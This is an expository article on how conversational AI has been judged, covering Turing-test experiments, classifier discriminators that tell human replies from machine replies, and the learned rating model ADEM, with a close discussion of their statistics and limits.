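# Automated and adversarial judges in place of human judges for conversational AI

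## Human interrogators and their limits

Conversational AI is software that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The earliest programs, from the 1960s, followed hand-written rules, while current ones are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A conversation has no fixed set of correct replies to check against, so researchers have long relied on people to judge these programs. The judges talk to a program or read what it wrote, then decide whether a person or a machine wrote it, or which of two answers is better. Researchers have also tried to automate this work with classifiers that label a reply as human or artificial, language models prompted to read and score conversations, and programs that ask the questions themselves.

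Evaluating a conversational AI involves two jobs. The *interrogator* converses with the program under test (the *evaluated system*) and chooses what to ask, and the *judge* gives the verdict. One person often does both, and much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters because someone can judge a finished conversation without having asked any of the questions, and a machine might do one job well and the other badly. The case for replacing people in either job depends on how well people have done both, and the longest record of their performance comes from the Turing test.

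### The imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, sends them questions, reads their typewritten answers and then says which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Most later versions replace the man and woman with a human and a machine. The interrogator tries to identify the human, and both hidden players, called *witnesses*, try to pass as human.

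Turing let the interrogator choose the questions and gave a few examples: a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The witness in his example takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man would likewise give itself away by adding instantly and perfectly.

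Turing said much less about scoring. The closest he came to a rule was a forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Researchers now run the Turing test in two forms. In the two-party form, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. In the three-party form, which is Turing's, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and picks the person. The three-party form is harder for the machine, for reasons given in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of how people write, and can't call both witnesses human, knowing that exactly one is. A high two-party score may come from judges who would accept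 anyone as human. If interrogators pick the machine half the time in the three-party form, they cannot tell it from a person.

### Contests and lenient judges

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, was long the best-known attempt to stage Turing's imitation game. Judges talked by terminal with programs and with human volunteers, then said which were which. The programs did badly in those years, and the more interesting errors were those in which judges mistook humans for programs. Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, examined the surviving transcripts and found nine people whom at least one judge had taken for a machine. Judges misidentified these people in 16 of their 57 dialogues. That 28% is not the general error rate, since the nine were chosen because somebody had misjudged them, and in six of the ten contests with usable records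 no judge made this mistake. Each of the nine also convinced most of their judges that they were human, so judges disagreed about the same person.

Lortie and Guitton also found that judges who gave the verdict "machine" had written more aggressively than those who gave the verdict "human". A hostile judge may draw stilted answers, or a judge who has already decided may stop being polite. Either way, the judge partly shaped the conversation. The scoring method also changed between contests. In some years judges sorted the terminals into human and machine, and in others they ranked them, rated them on a five-point scale or split 100% between two of them. Lortie and Guitton had to set their own cut-offs before they could compare the contests.

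Judges were also poor at assessing their own performance. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students judged nine of the 96 tests in the 2008 final and then wrote that the machines had been easy to spot. *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) disputed their account, and Shah and Warwick later reported that the group had been right in five of the nine tests.

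The most famous claim that a machine passed the Turing test concerns Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Warwick and Shah, who organised the event, defend the result in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They turn Turing's forecast into a pass mark, under which a machine passes if interrogators fail to identify it in at least 30% of its five-minute tests. They count an "unsure" verdict as a failure to identify the machine. They report that thirty judges took part and that Goostman passed on the basis of ten transcripts.

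One of the ten shows how loose the judging was. The judge, an expert on robotics, asked both witnesses for their height, weight, sex and age. The human gave short, flat answers, while Goostman dodged, joked and asked questions back. The organisers had told every judge that each pair held one human and one machine, yet this judge marked both as human. Goostman may have been convincing, but a verdict that the rules excluded is at least as much evidence about the judge and the score sheet as about Goostman.

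### Five minutes with a language model

Jones and Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025, ran a far more careful version. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator used a split screen to chat with another participant and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the median game had eight messages.

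The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models were instructed to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given some background on the game and recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also played with a *persona prompt*, an instruction to play a particular human character, in this case a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Jones and Bergen later ran a second experiment with 205 people from Prolific. Every game lasted a full 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn.

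| Evaluated system | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

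A win rate near 50% is hard to interpret, because bored interrogators clicking at random would produce it too. ELIZA serves as a check on this. Interrogators judged it to be the human well below half the time, so most of them were paying some attention. Guessing would not produce GPT-4.5's 73% either, so interrogators could evidently tell the two witnesses apart, but they usually mistook the machine for the human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people compare a witness with their own ideas of a human and an AI, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real stranger does. ELIZA won some votes this way, from people who thought it was too rude to be an AI.

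Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, a program then about sixty years old, came within three points of the 2014 pass mark of 30%.

The interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. To explain their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the style of writing (27%), then the flow of the exchange (23%), and many said only that they could tell. The interrogators who did best typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, but few interrogators did either. Jones and Bergen cannot say whether these tricks work or whether sharper interrogators happened to use them.

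### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen ran their games in English, with participants in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less text to train on and whose everyday spoken form differs a good deal from the written standard. They registered the prediction in advance and ran the test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. The judge sent each question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together, said which was human and gave a reason. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

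Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 counted as undecided because the judge gave the lowest confidence rating. The prediction failed, but the sample is small, and a true accuracy of two in three would still fall just inside the margin of error. The prompt also helped the model by instructing it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue. However, Segersven and Henttonen used a persona prompt that the model generated from their description of the experiment, rather than writing one themselves.

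Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, in 23 rounds of question and answer. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. The model wrote colloquial Finnish, and the person often wrote standard Finnish. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal history, such as memories and tastes. Probing for known weaknesses of language models may also have helped, but the evidence is borderline.

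### What a verdict depends on

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) repeats the common criticism that the Turing test is hard to standardise. The experiments make this criticism more specific by varying the judge, the questions and the length of the chat, and showing that some of these matter more than others.

Results depend heavily on who judges. LLaMA with its persona won 45% of games when undergraduates judged and 65% when Prolific workers did. The first figure alone would suggest that the model was roughly as convincing as the human witnesses, and the second that it was more convincing. Part of the gap may come from the witnesses, since the undergraduates were looking for a fellow student and could ask about campus life. Nobody has found a dependable way to pick good judges in advance. In Jones and Bergen's data, neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot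 use consistently predicted accuracy.

How well people tell humans from machines also depends on the questions asked, including the experimenter's own. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people two written answers to a short story about deception, irony or something similar, one by a person and one by a model. Some had to pick the human answer and others the machine's. These tasks are logically the same, since identifying one answer also identifies the other. But with GPT-5's answers, people told to find the machine scored 0.77 on a standard measure of discrimination, where zero means guessing, while people told to find the human scored 0.27.

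Zhao and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. The difference was therefore present in the text, and people mostly missed it. A machine can pass because its output matches human output or because the judge overlooks a difference that a better judge would catch, and the win rate is the same in both cases. The experiment used answers to set stories, and live chat with a persona prompt may leave fewer such differences. People did better with spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where they were right about 73% of the time.

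Longer chats have not consistently helped interrogators detect machines. Warwick and Shah thought in 2015 that a machine could hardly pass as human for twenty minutes, but when Jones and Bergen tripled the time from five minutes to 15, LLaMA's win rate stayed at 56%. Within the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. In the five-minute games, longer conversations were associated with better detection of LLaMA, but not of the machines overall. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people read simulated social-media discussions, also found no significant effect of length. An hour of live chat with a persistent interrogator might still produce a different result. The Finnish games ran that long, but typically contained only five questions.

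Human judging is also labour-intensive, because each three-party game occupies two people, an interrogator and a human witness. The 396 games in the 15-minute experiment took 198 hours of people's time to produce three win rates, not counting recruitment or discarded data. The work has to be repeated for each new model. The transcripts can be reused, however, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has given 557 pairs of them to machine judges.

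### "Objective" and "adversarial"

People who propose automated judges often promise objectivity, and the word covers at least three properties.

- **Repeatability:** the same judge gives the same verdict on the same material a second time.
- **Agreement:** different judges give the same verdict on the same material.
- **Correctness:** the verdict is true.

A live Turing test can hardly measure repeatability, because the second conversation is never the same as the first, and GPT-4.5 was no longer available even for a second experiment. Judges at the Loebner Prize visibly disagreed. But neither repeatability nor agreement guarantees correctness. The sixteen Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language agreed about what it meant, and relying on it made them wrong far more often than right. A program that applied the same rule would give the same wrong answers every time.

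"Adversarial" is just as ambiguous. It can describe a judge who tries to expose the system, as every interrogator in a Turing test is supposed to do, a judge trained on the system's own outputs to detect its particular weaknesses, or a system trained to beat the judge. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test adversarial only in the sense that interrogators are free to probe for weak points. Their interrogators had no training and received no feedback between rounds. Their machines weren't trained against the interrogators either, although the persona prompt was the best of five in an exploratory trial, which fitted the system to its judges to a mild degree. The distinction matters because a system's score against an untrained human is little guide to how it would do against a trained judge, and a judge that works on systems built without regard to it may fail on a system built to satisfy it.

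"Is it human?" and "is it good?" are different questions, and a system can do better on one by doing worse on the other. In Jones and Bergen's games, the witness's ignorance of something was among the reasons for a verdict that best predicted it was right. A machine built to pass should therefore hide part of what it knows, much as Turing's witness got the sum wrong. The prompt in the Finnish test told the model not to aim at seeming intelligent or helpful, but most people who use an assistant want the reverse. The judge is also checked differently for each question. The experimenter in a Turing test knows which witness was the machine and can mark every verdict right or wrong. Experimenters often have no such fact to check whether an answer is kind, clear or useful, so they usually compare the judge's opinion with other people's.

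## Classifiers trained to tell human replies from machine replies

Researchers running a Turing test know whether each reply came from a human or a machine, so they can train a program as the judge without anyone having to rate the replies. They give a classifier many replies labelled "human" or "machine", and it learns whatever features separate the two. Such a classifier is called a *discriminator*, and scoring a system by how often the discriminator labels its replies "human" is a form of *adversarial evaluation*.

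The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect messages along with the replies that people gave to them.
2. For half of the messages, replace the human reply with one from the evaluated system.
3. Train the discriminator on most of these pairs of message and reply, so that it predicts which replies are human.
4. Run it on the remaining pairs and count its errors.

An accuracy of 50% on the remaining pairs means that the discriminator cannot distinguish the machine's replies from people's, and 100% means that it labels every pair correctly. The test has to use pairs left out of training because a large classifier can memorise the labels of its training pairs, and would then score well on them even if people and the machine wrote identically.

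The discriminator judges a reply to one message, or the last line of a short exchange. It can't ask questions, so it can't try the bizarre ones that Jones and Bergen's most successful interrogators used. Unlike those interrogators, it learns from thousands of labelled examples.

### From missing words to email replies

The idea came from work on filling in missing words. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted to compare a new kind of language model with a standard one. The obvious measure, the probability each model gives to the right words, took too much computation for this task, so they cut the last fifth off sentences from a collection of e-books, had each model supply an ending, and trained classifiers to tell the completed sentences from the originals. They used 320,000 sentences, half of them with their true endings, and kept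 a tenth for the final test. Their score, the "adversarial error", is the classifier's accuracy minus 50%, so a lower score is better.

One discriminator looked only at which words a sentence contained, and the other was a neural network that read the words in order. The word-based discriminator distinguished the standard model's replies from human ones with 78% accuracy and the new model's with 72%. The neural network reached 89% and 86%. The new model was harder to detect in both cases, but the size of its lead and how close to human either model seemed depended on the discriminator.

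The standard model often ended sentences with stock phrases such as "he said". When Bowman and colleagues scored the completed sentences by their probability under a separate language model, the two systems scored almost the same, with the standard one marginally better. Stock phrases are probable, so they raised the standard model's score even though they helped the discriminators identify its sentences as machine-written.

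*Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (Kannan and Vinyals, 2017) applied the method to conversation. It evaluated a copy of the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. Besides being expensive, human judging was a poor fit because Google's engineers weren't allowed to read users' email. The discriminator was a neural network that read an email and a reply and estimated the probability that a person had written the reply. Its accuracy was 62.5%, which Kannan and Vinyals thought might be surprisingly high, since the discriminator was no more powerful than the model it was judging.

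To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers generated 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them twice, once by the discriminator's score and once by the generating model's own probability. The discriminator relied heavily on length, giving higher scores to longer replies even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (the average rank correlation was −0.02). The discriminator tended to rank "Ya" above "Yes" and consistently left "Thank you" out of its top choices.

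Favoring long and unusual replies makes some sense. People had already noticed that systems of this kind wrote replies that were too short and too generic, and the discriminator learned to detect both faults without anyone specifying them. But being long or unusual doesn't make a reply good. Kannan and Vinyals say so, and they also admit they have no evidence that a system that fools the discriminator more often would do better with human raters.

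They still saw a practical use for the discriminator. Having people judge every new system consistently would be ideal but prohibitively expensive. A model trained once on human ratings would be cheap to reuse, but it might work badly on new systems, and researchers would gradually find its weak spots. A discriminator needs no human ratings and is simple to train for any system, so each research group could supply its own, and a new system would have to be tested against all of them.

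### What the accuracy measures

A discriminator's accuracy has a precise statistical meaning, which Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, set out for generated text. Take a single message. Let h(r) be the probability that a person answers it with the reply r, and m(r) the probability that the machine does. The *total variation distance* (TV) between people and the machine is half the sum of the differences over all possible replies:

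TV = ½ Σ |h(r) − m(r)|

It is 0 if people and the machine give every reply equally often, and 1 if they never give the same reply. (A footnote in the paper leaves out the half, but the proof in its appendix includes it, and the results below need it.)

Suppose now that a reply is equally likely to come from a person or from the machine. The best possible discriminator names whichever source gives that reply more often. Adding up its chances of being right over all replies gives

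best accuracy = ½ Σ max(h(r), m(r)) = ½ + ½ TV.

Suppose that people asked whether they are coming to a party answer "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30% and "maybe" 20%, while a machine answers "yes" 80% of the time, "no" 20% and never "maybe". The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 65%. The discriminator reaches it by guessing "machine" for every "yes" and "human" for everything else.

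Because no discriminator can be more accurate than the best possible one, an accuracy of *a* implies that TV is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. Kannan and Vinyals's 62.5% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.25. Their discriminator labeled real replies "human" 25 percentage points more often than it did machine replies.

A discriminator's accuracy is only a lower limit on how well machine replies can be told from human ones. An accuracy of 62.5% may come from an excellent discriminator facing a very humanlike machine, or from a crude one facing a machine that a better discriminator would catch every time. Hashimoto and colleagues note that such a score may show that a model is poor but can't certify that it is good. An accuracy of 95% shows that the machine's replies are distinguishable from human ones, even if the discriminator is flawed. An accuracy of 50% is evidence that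 the machine is humanlike only if the discriminator has been shown to be competent.

Sampling error matters most in small tests. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) use a classifier's accuracy on fresh examples to test whether two collections come from the same source. If they do, the accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of test examples. That is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and half a point for 10,000. Examples used to train the discriminator can't also be used to test it, so when data is limited, a larger test set leaves fewer examples for training. A simple classifier needs fewer training examples but misses subtler differences. Kannan and Vinyals don't give the number of emails in their test, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 62.5%.

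### Variety as well as quality

Each of the machine's answers in the party example is fine on its own, and a person who read just one would have no reason to be suspicious. The discriminator succeeds only because the machine says "yes" too often and never says "maybe", a pattern that appears across its replies as a whole. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ, so a lack of variety counts against a machine as much as bad replies do.

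Hashimoto and colleagues argue that human judges fail here because they have a fair idea of what other people say but don't know how often a particular machine says something. Their extreme case is a model that copies sentences from its training data. Judges pass each sentence because a human wrote it, even though the model can't produce anything new.

Their own measure, HUSE, combines human judgement with information available only from the machine. The best possible discriminator needs only two numbers about a reply, h(r) and m(r). Researchers can compute m(r) directly for many language models. Nobody can compute h(r), so Hashimoto and colleagues asked twenty paid online workers to rate how typical each reply was and used the average rating instead. On sentences from Reddit, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with how often the sentence occurred. They then labelled each reply as human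 or machine according to the majority of the 16 replies closest to it on the two numbers. HUSE is twice the resulting error rate, so it runs from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable).

They tried this on a chatbot trained on 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and responses. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words, and used 100 human replies and 100 machine replies for each setting. Lowering the temperature makes the replies safer and more alike.

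| Chatbot's score | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Using human ratings only | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Using human ratings and the machine's probabilities (HUSE) | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature cut the discriminator's implied accuracy from 72% to 54% when it used only the ratings, which would make the chatbot almost indistinguishable from people. When the machine's own probabilities were included, accuracy rose slightly, to about 75%. That rise is within the margin of error for 200 replies, but the gap between the two accuracies at the lower temperature is far too large to be chance. The lower temperature had improved individual replies but made the set of replies less varied.

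Whether a lack of variety is a defect depends on what the system is for. Hashimoto and colleagues want variety in open-ended tasks such as small talk and storytelling, but accept that a few good outputs are enough for some tasks. Someone who asks an assistant for a train time doesn't care whether its answers vary as much as people's do. An assistant that answered better than people would also be easy to distinguish from them, so a discriminator would give it a lower score. As one remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest comparing the machine with experts instead of ordinary people.

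HUSE is also less automatic than an ordinary discriminator. It required 4,000 human ratings for each setting of the chatbot, and it works only when researchers can access the model's probabilities.

### Testing the discriminator

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, made the most thorough attempt to check whether a discriminator was reliable. They define *adversarial success* as one minus the discriminator's accuracy. A system scores 0 if the discriminator always tells its replies from human ones, and 0.5 if its replies can't be distinguished from human ones. But a discriminator that labels replies at random also produces a score of 0.5, which makes the system seem humanlike even if it isn't.

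Li and colleagues therefore gave their discriminators four tests for which they knew the right score in advance.

| Dialogues labelled "human" | Dialogues labelled "machine" | Right adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Also human | 0.5 |
| Machine | Also machine | 0.5 |
| Human | Random lines | 0 |
| Human | Human, with each reply replaced by the line that followed it | 0 |

The *evaluator reliability error* is the average distance from the right score over the four tests. It was 0.232 for a classifier that used only individual words, 0.209 and 0.193 for two neural networks, and 0.152 for a classifier that combined words, the output of a neural network and the probabilities from a language model. Li and colleagues used the network with an error of 0.193 for the rest of their work because it learned directly from the text, without hand-picked features. They acknowledged that it was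 less reliable than the combined classifier.

These errors look small, but random guessing would have an error of only 0.25, because it would be exactly right on the two tests where nothing separates the classes and wrong by 0.5 on the two where something does. By that standard, the word-based classifier had learned very little, and the network that Li and colleagues chose was closer to random guessing than to a perfect score. If the network scored about 0.5 where it should have, it must have mislabelled nearly 40% of the dialogues in the other two tests. Those tests are hard, especially the one with shifted replies, where every line is human and comes from the same conversation. They test whether a discriminator can recognise that a reply doesn't fit the message, which may be a different skill from recognising a machine's style.

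Li and colleagues used this discriminator to compare several ways of generating replies with a neural chatbot. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable word at every step, *beam search* looks for the most probable reply as a whole, and *sampling* draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. They also included two systems designed to avoid bland replies. One favoured replies from which the original message could be guessed, and the other penalised phrases that are common whatever the message. Two more systems were trained adversarially, with the score from a separate discriminator as the reward. One was rewarded for whole replies and the other step by step.

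| System | Adversarial success | Accuracy at telling its replies from random human lines |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Favouring replies that point back to the message | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Penalising common phrases | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Adversarial training, whole-reply reward | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, stepwise reward | 0.098 | 0.952 |
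| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |

Sampling beat every other method by a wide margin. Its score corresponds to a classifier accuracy of 62.8%, almost the same as Kannan and Vinyals had found for sampled email replies. But the sampled replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. The system answered "well everything you did was totally untrue" when asked how long "this falling sickness" had lasted, and it repeated the word "objects" over and over in reply to a remark about a medical test.

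The right-hand column shows how often a classifier trained by Li and colleagues could separate a system's replies from human lines picked at random, which have no connection with the message. It succeeded about 95% of the time for greedy replies but only 68% of the time for sampled ones. Sampled replies were hard to tell from real answers, but also fairly hard to tell from random lines. This check showed that many sampled replies didn't answer the message, which the discriminator had not detected.

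Total variation distance explains much of the rest. A system that uses greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same message. If 2% of people would give that reply, the distance is 0.98 and the best possible discriminator is right 99% of the time, however good the reply is. Greedy decoding was therefore bound to score badly, and sampling to benefit from its variety. Kannan and Vinyals had also noticed that sampled replies are harder for discriminators to detect, even though a system generally gives people better replies when it does some searching for the most probable one.

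In the check against random lines, a low score in the right-hand column is a warning sign, but a high one doesn't establish that the replies are relevant. A classifier can easily tell a stock phrase from a random human line because the phrase is dull, whether or not it fits the message.

For each of 200 messages, Li and colleagues also had three people compare a reply from an adversarially trained system with one from a system designed to avoid bland replies. The adversarially trained system won 62% of the comparisons, lost 18% and tied 20%. In comparisons of three-turn conversations that each system held with itself, it won 72% and lost 10%. These results are good evidence that the training helped, but weaker evidence that adversarial success measures quality, because both systems scored below 0.1 and the judges never saw the sampling system, whose score did not seem to match its quality.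 Adversarial success did rank beam search, greedy decoding and the system that favoured replies pointing back to the message in the same order as human judges had in an earlier experiment.

### Discriminators and people on the same replies

Few researchers have given people the discriminator's exact task. Bruni and Fernández (2017) did so in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, using dialogue from telephone calls, film scripts and film subtitles. Unlike the other discriminators, theirs was trained without machine-written replies. It learned from about 3.3 million short passages in which the last line was either the real one or a random substitute.

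They first tested the discriminator on the task they had trained it for. Three people and the discriminator judged whether the last line of each of 900 passages was the real one. People were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the corpus, and the discriminator 58% to 74%. The people often disagreed with each other, with agreement of about 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They more often mistook a random line for the real one than rejected a real one. With only a line or two of context, people can usually imagine a conversation in which the line makes sense.

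Then they replaced the random lines with replies from a simple neural chatbot.

| Source of dialogue | Discriminator's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 57% | 52% |
| Film scripts | 63% | 47% |
| Film subtitles | 70% | 51% |

People did no better than guessing, and they identified only 20% to 34% of the machine's replies as machine-written. The discriminator did better on all three, even though it had not been trained on this chatbot or any other.

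The samples were small, however, with 30 generated replies and 30 real ones per corpus. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, guessing on 60 items has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The 57% for telephone calls could easily be luck, the 63% is borderline, and the 70% is unlikely to be luck. Overall, the discriminator got 114 of 180 right, which is well beyond chance. Bruni and Fernández also left out repeated replies, because these would have made the task trivial for people. This made the comparison fairer to the machine in one sense, but it hid the chatbot's repetition, which any user would soon notice.

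The discriminator's internal representations of the message and the reply were more alike in passages that it labelled real. It seems to have picked up a statistical relatedness that people don't consciously notice. Its labels barely agreed with those of the human majority, and on the telephone calls they agreed less than chance would predict. Bruni and Fernández leave open whether sensitivity to such patterns helps in building conversational systems.

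*End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (Ludwig, 2017) compared a discriminator's preferences with people's more directly, in a small experiment. Ludwig trained one chatbot in the ordinary way and another against a discriminator, and had 25 volunteers pick the better of the two replies at each point in ten short dialogues. The discriminator estimated word by word whether a person had written the reply, and the product of these estimates was the reply's score. Because the estimates were below 1, longer replies tended to score lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the discriminator's choices and the volunteers' was 0.41, rising to 0.58 after Ludwig corrected for length.

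Length thus affected Ludwig's scores in the opposite direction from Kannan and Vinyals's, purely because of how he calculated the score. His comparison of the two chatbots was also not independent, since the discriminator had helped train one of them.

In *On the Use of Linguistic Features*, Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) review automatic ways of scoring chatbots. They list one advantage of discriminators, which is that they need no human ratings of quality. They also warn that a discriminator can overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training data, such as the habits of one particular chatbot, and working badly elsewhere. They repeat Kannan and Vinyals's 2017 caveat that nobody had shown that fooling the discriminator correlates with better human ratings.

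### The method on recent language models

Social scientists have recently revived the method to test language models that simulate people, for example in artificial social networks. The method suits this purpose better, because the simulations are meant to match the human distribution. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine freely available models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model designed for analysing text, on equal numbers of human and machine replies. They repeated the training three times and averaged the results.

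Accuracy never fell below 85%, which implies a TV of at least 0.7. Pagan and colleagues tried to make the models more convincing with better prompts, examples of the user's style and further training on real replies. They also had the models write twenty replies at a time and kept the least detectable. Even then, the classifier was right 70% to 80% of the time. Examples of style helped a little, while further training and descriptions of the user's personality either didn't help or made the replies easier to detect. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than the versions without that training.

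Some of this accuracy may come from the set-up. The human replies were randomly selected and didn't answer the same posts as the machine's, so differences in topic could have helped the classifier. The one-sentence limit may also have helped, since word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. Eight of the nine models were also small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, although the one large model, with 70 billion, was no more humanlike. The closest evidence for a leading commercial model comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose simple classifier separated GPT-5's answers from people's about 92% of the time. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise reports that classifiers can still detect model-written posts on X, particularly those produced by prompting alone.

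Pagan and colleagues also examined which features distinguished machine replies from human ones. A second classifier, built on features that people can interpret, relied heavily on how toxic a reply was and, for replies on X, on hashtags and emojis. The models differed from people in emotional tone too. Detection scores alone don't capture all of these differences. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus were among the hardest for the BERT classifier to detect, but their replies were among the furthest from human replies in topic and emotion.

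Replies chosen to evade the classifier were further in meaning from what the real user had written. Choosing replies for closeness in meaning did not consistently make them harder to detect.

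## Models that predict human ratings, and judges trained against attackers

A discriminator estimates whether a human or a machine wrote a reply, not how good the reply is. The other early approach was to pay people to rate replies and then train a model to predict their ratings. The best-known of these models worked badly on new systems and was easy to fool, much as Kannan and Vinyals had feared.

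### How ADEM scores a reply

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) presented ADEM, an "automatic dialogue evaluation model". At the time, many researchers scored chatbots with formulas borrowed from machine translation. The most popular, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with a *reference reply*, usually the one a person gave. This works badly for conversation. If someone suggests seeing a film and the reference is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!", the reply "Nah, let's do something active" is sensible but shares no words with it.

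ADEM takes three inputs: the conversation so far (the *context*), the reference reply and the candidate reply to be scored. A neural network, trained beforehand to predict the next line of a conversation, turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Writing **c**, **r** and **x** for the vectors of the context, reference and candidate, the score is

score = (**c**ᵀM**x** + **r**ᵀN**x** − α) / β

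M and N are matrices, or tables of weights, and α and β are constants that put the initial predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. The first term is large when the candidate's vector matches the context's, and the second is large when it matches the reference's. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared differences between ADEM's scores and people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights.

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who scored the overall quality of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Each conversation had four replies: two from programs that pick an existing message, one from a neural network that writes its own, and one written by a worker for the study. Lowe and colleagues bought only one rating per reply so their budget would cover more replies. They dropped raters who were careless or disagreed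 too much with others. Typical agreement among the rest was 0.63 out of a possible 1.

### Agreement with human raters

ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings on 616 replies left out of training, compared with at most 0.15 for BLEU and similar formulas. ADEM therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. No model could have accounted for all of it, because a single person's rating is noisy.

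Averaging the scores for each source of replies gave a much higher correlation, 0.954. This is weak evidence of agreement about which system is best, because the correlation was calculated from only four points, one of which was for the human writers.

An evaluator is most useful if it can judge systems that didn't exist when it was trained. To test ADEM on unfamiliar sources, Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out one source's replies and then testing it on them. The correlations with human ratings were 0.20 and 0.03 for the two programs that pick existing messages, and 0.15 for both the neural network and the human writers. Some drop is expected, since replies from one source probably vary less in quality than replies from four. Even so, the paper's claim that ADEM generalised to every source except one was generous.

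The ADEM paper won an award at a leading conference, but its first author, Ryan Lowe, later wrote that ADEM generalised quite poorly. Writing on ML Retrospectives, a website for researchers' reflections on their own papers, he added that, to his knowledge, nobody had used it to evaluate a dialogue system. He also disclosed an experiment that the paper had left out. He and his colleagues had tested ADEM on ratings from an earlier project, some of them for Twitter conversations, and found no correlation with human judgement. They attributed this to differences in how they had collected the ratings.

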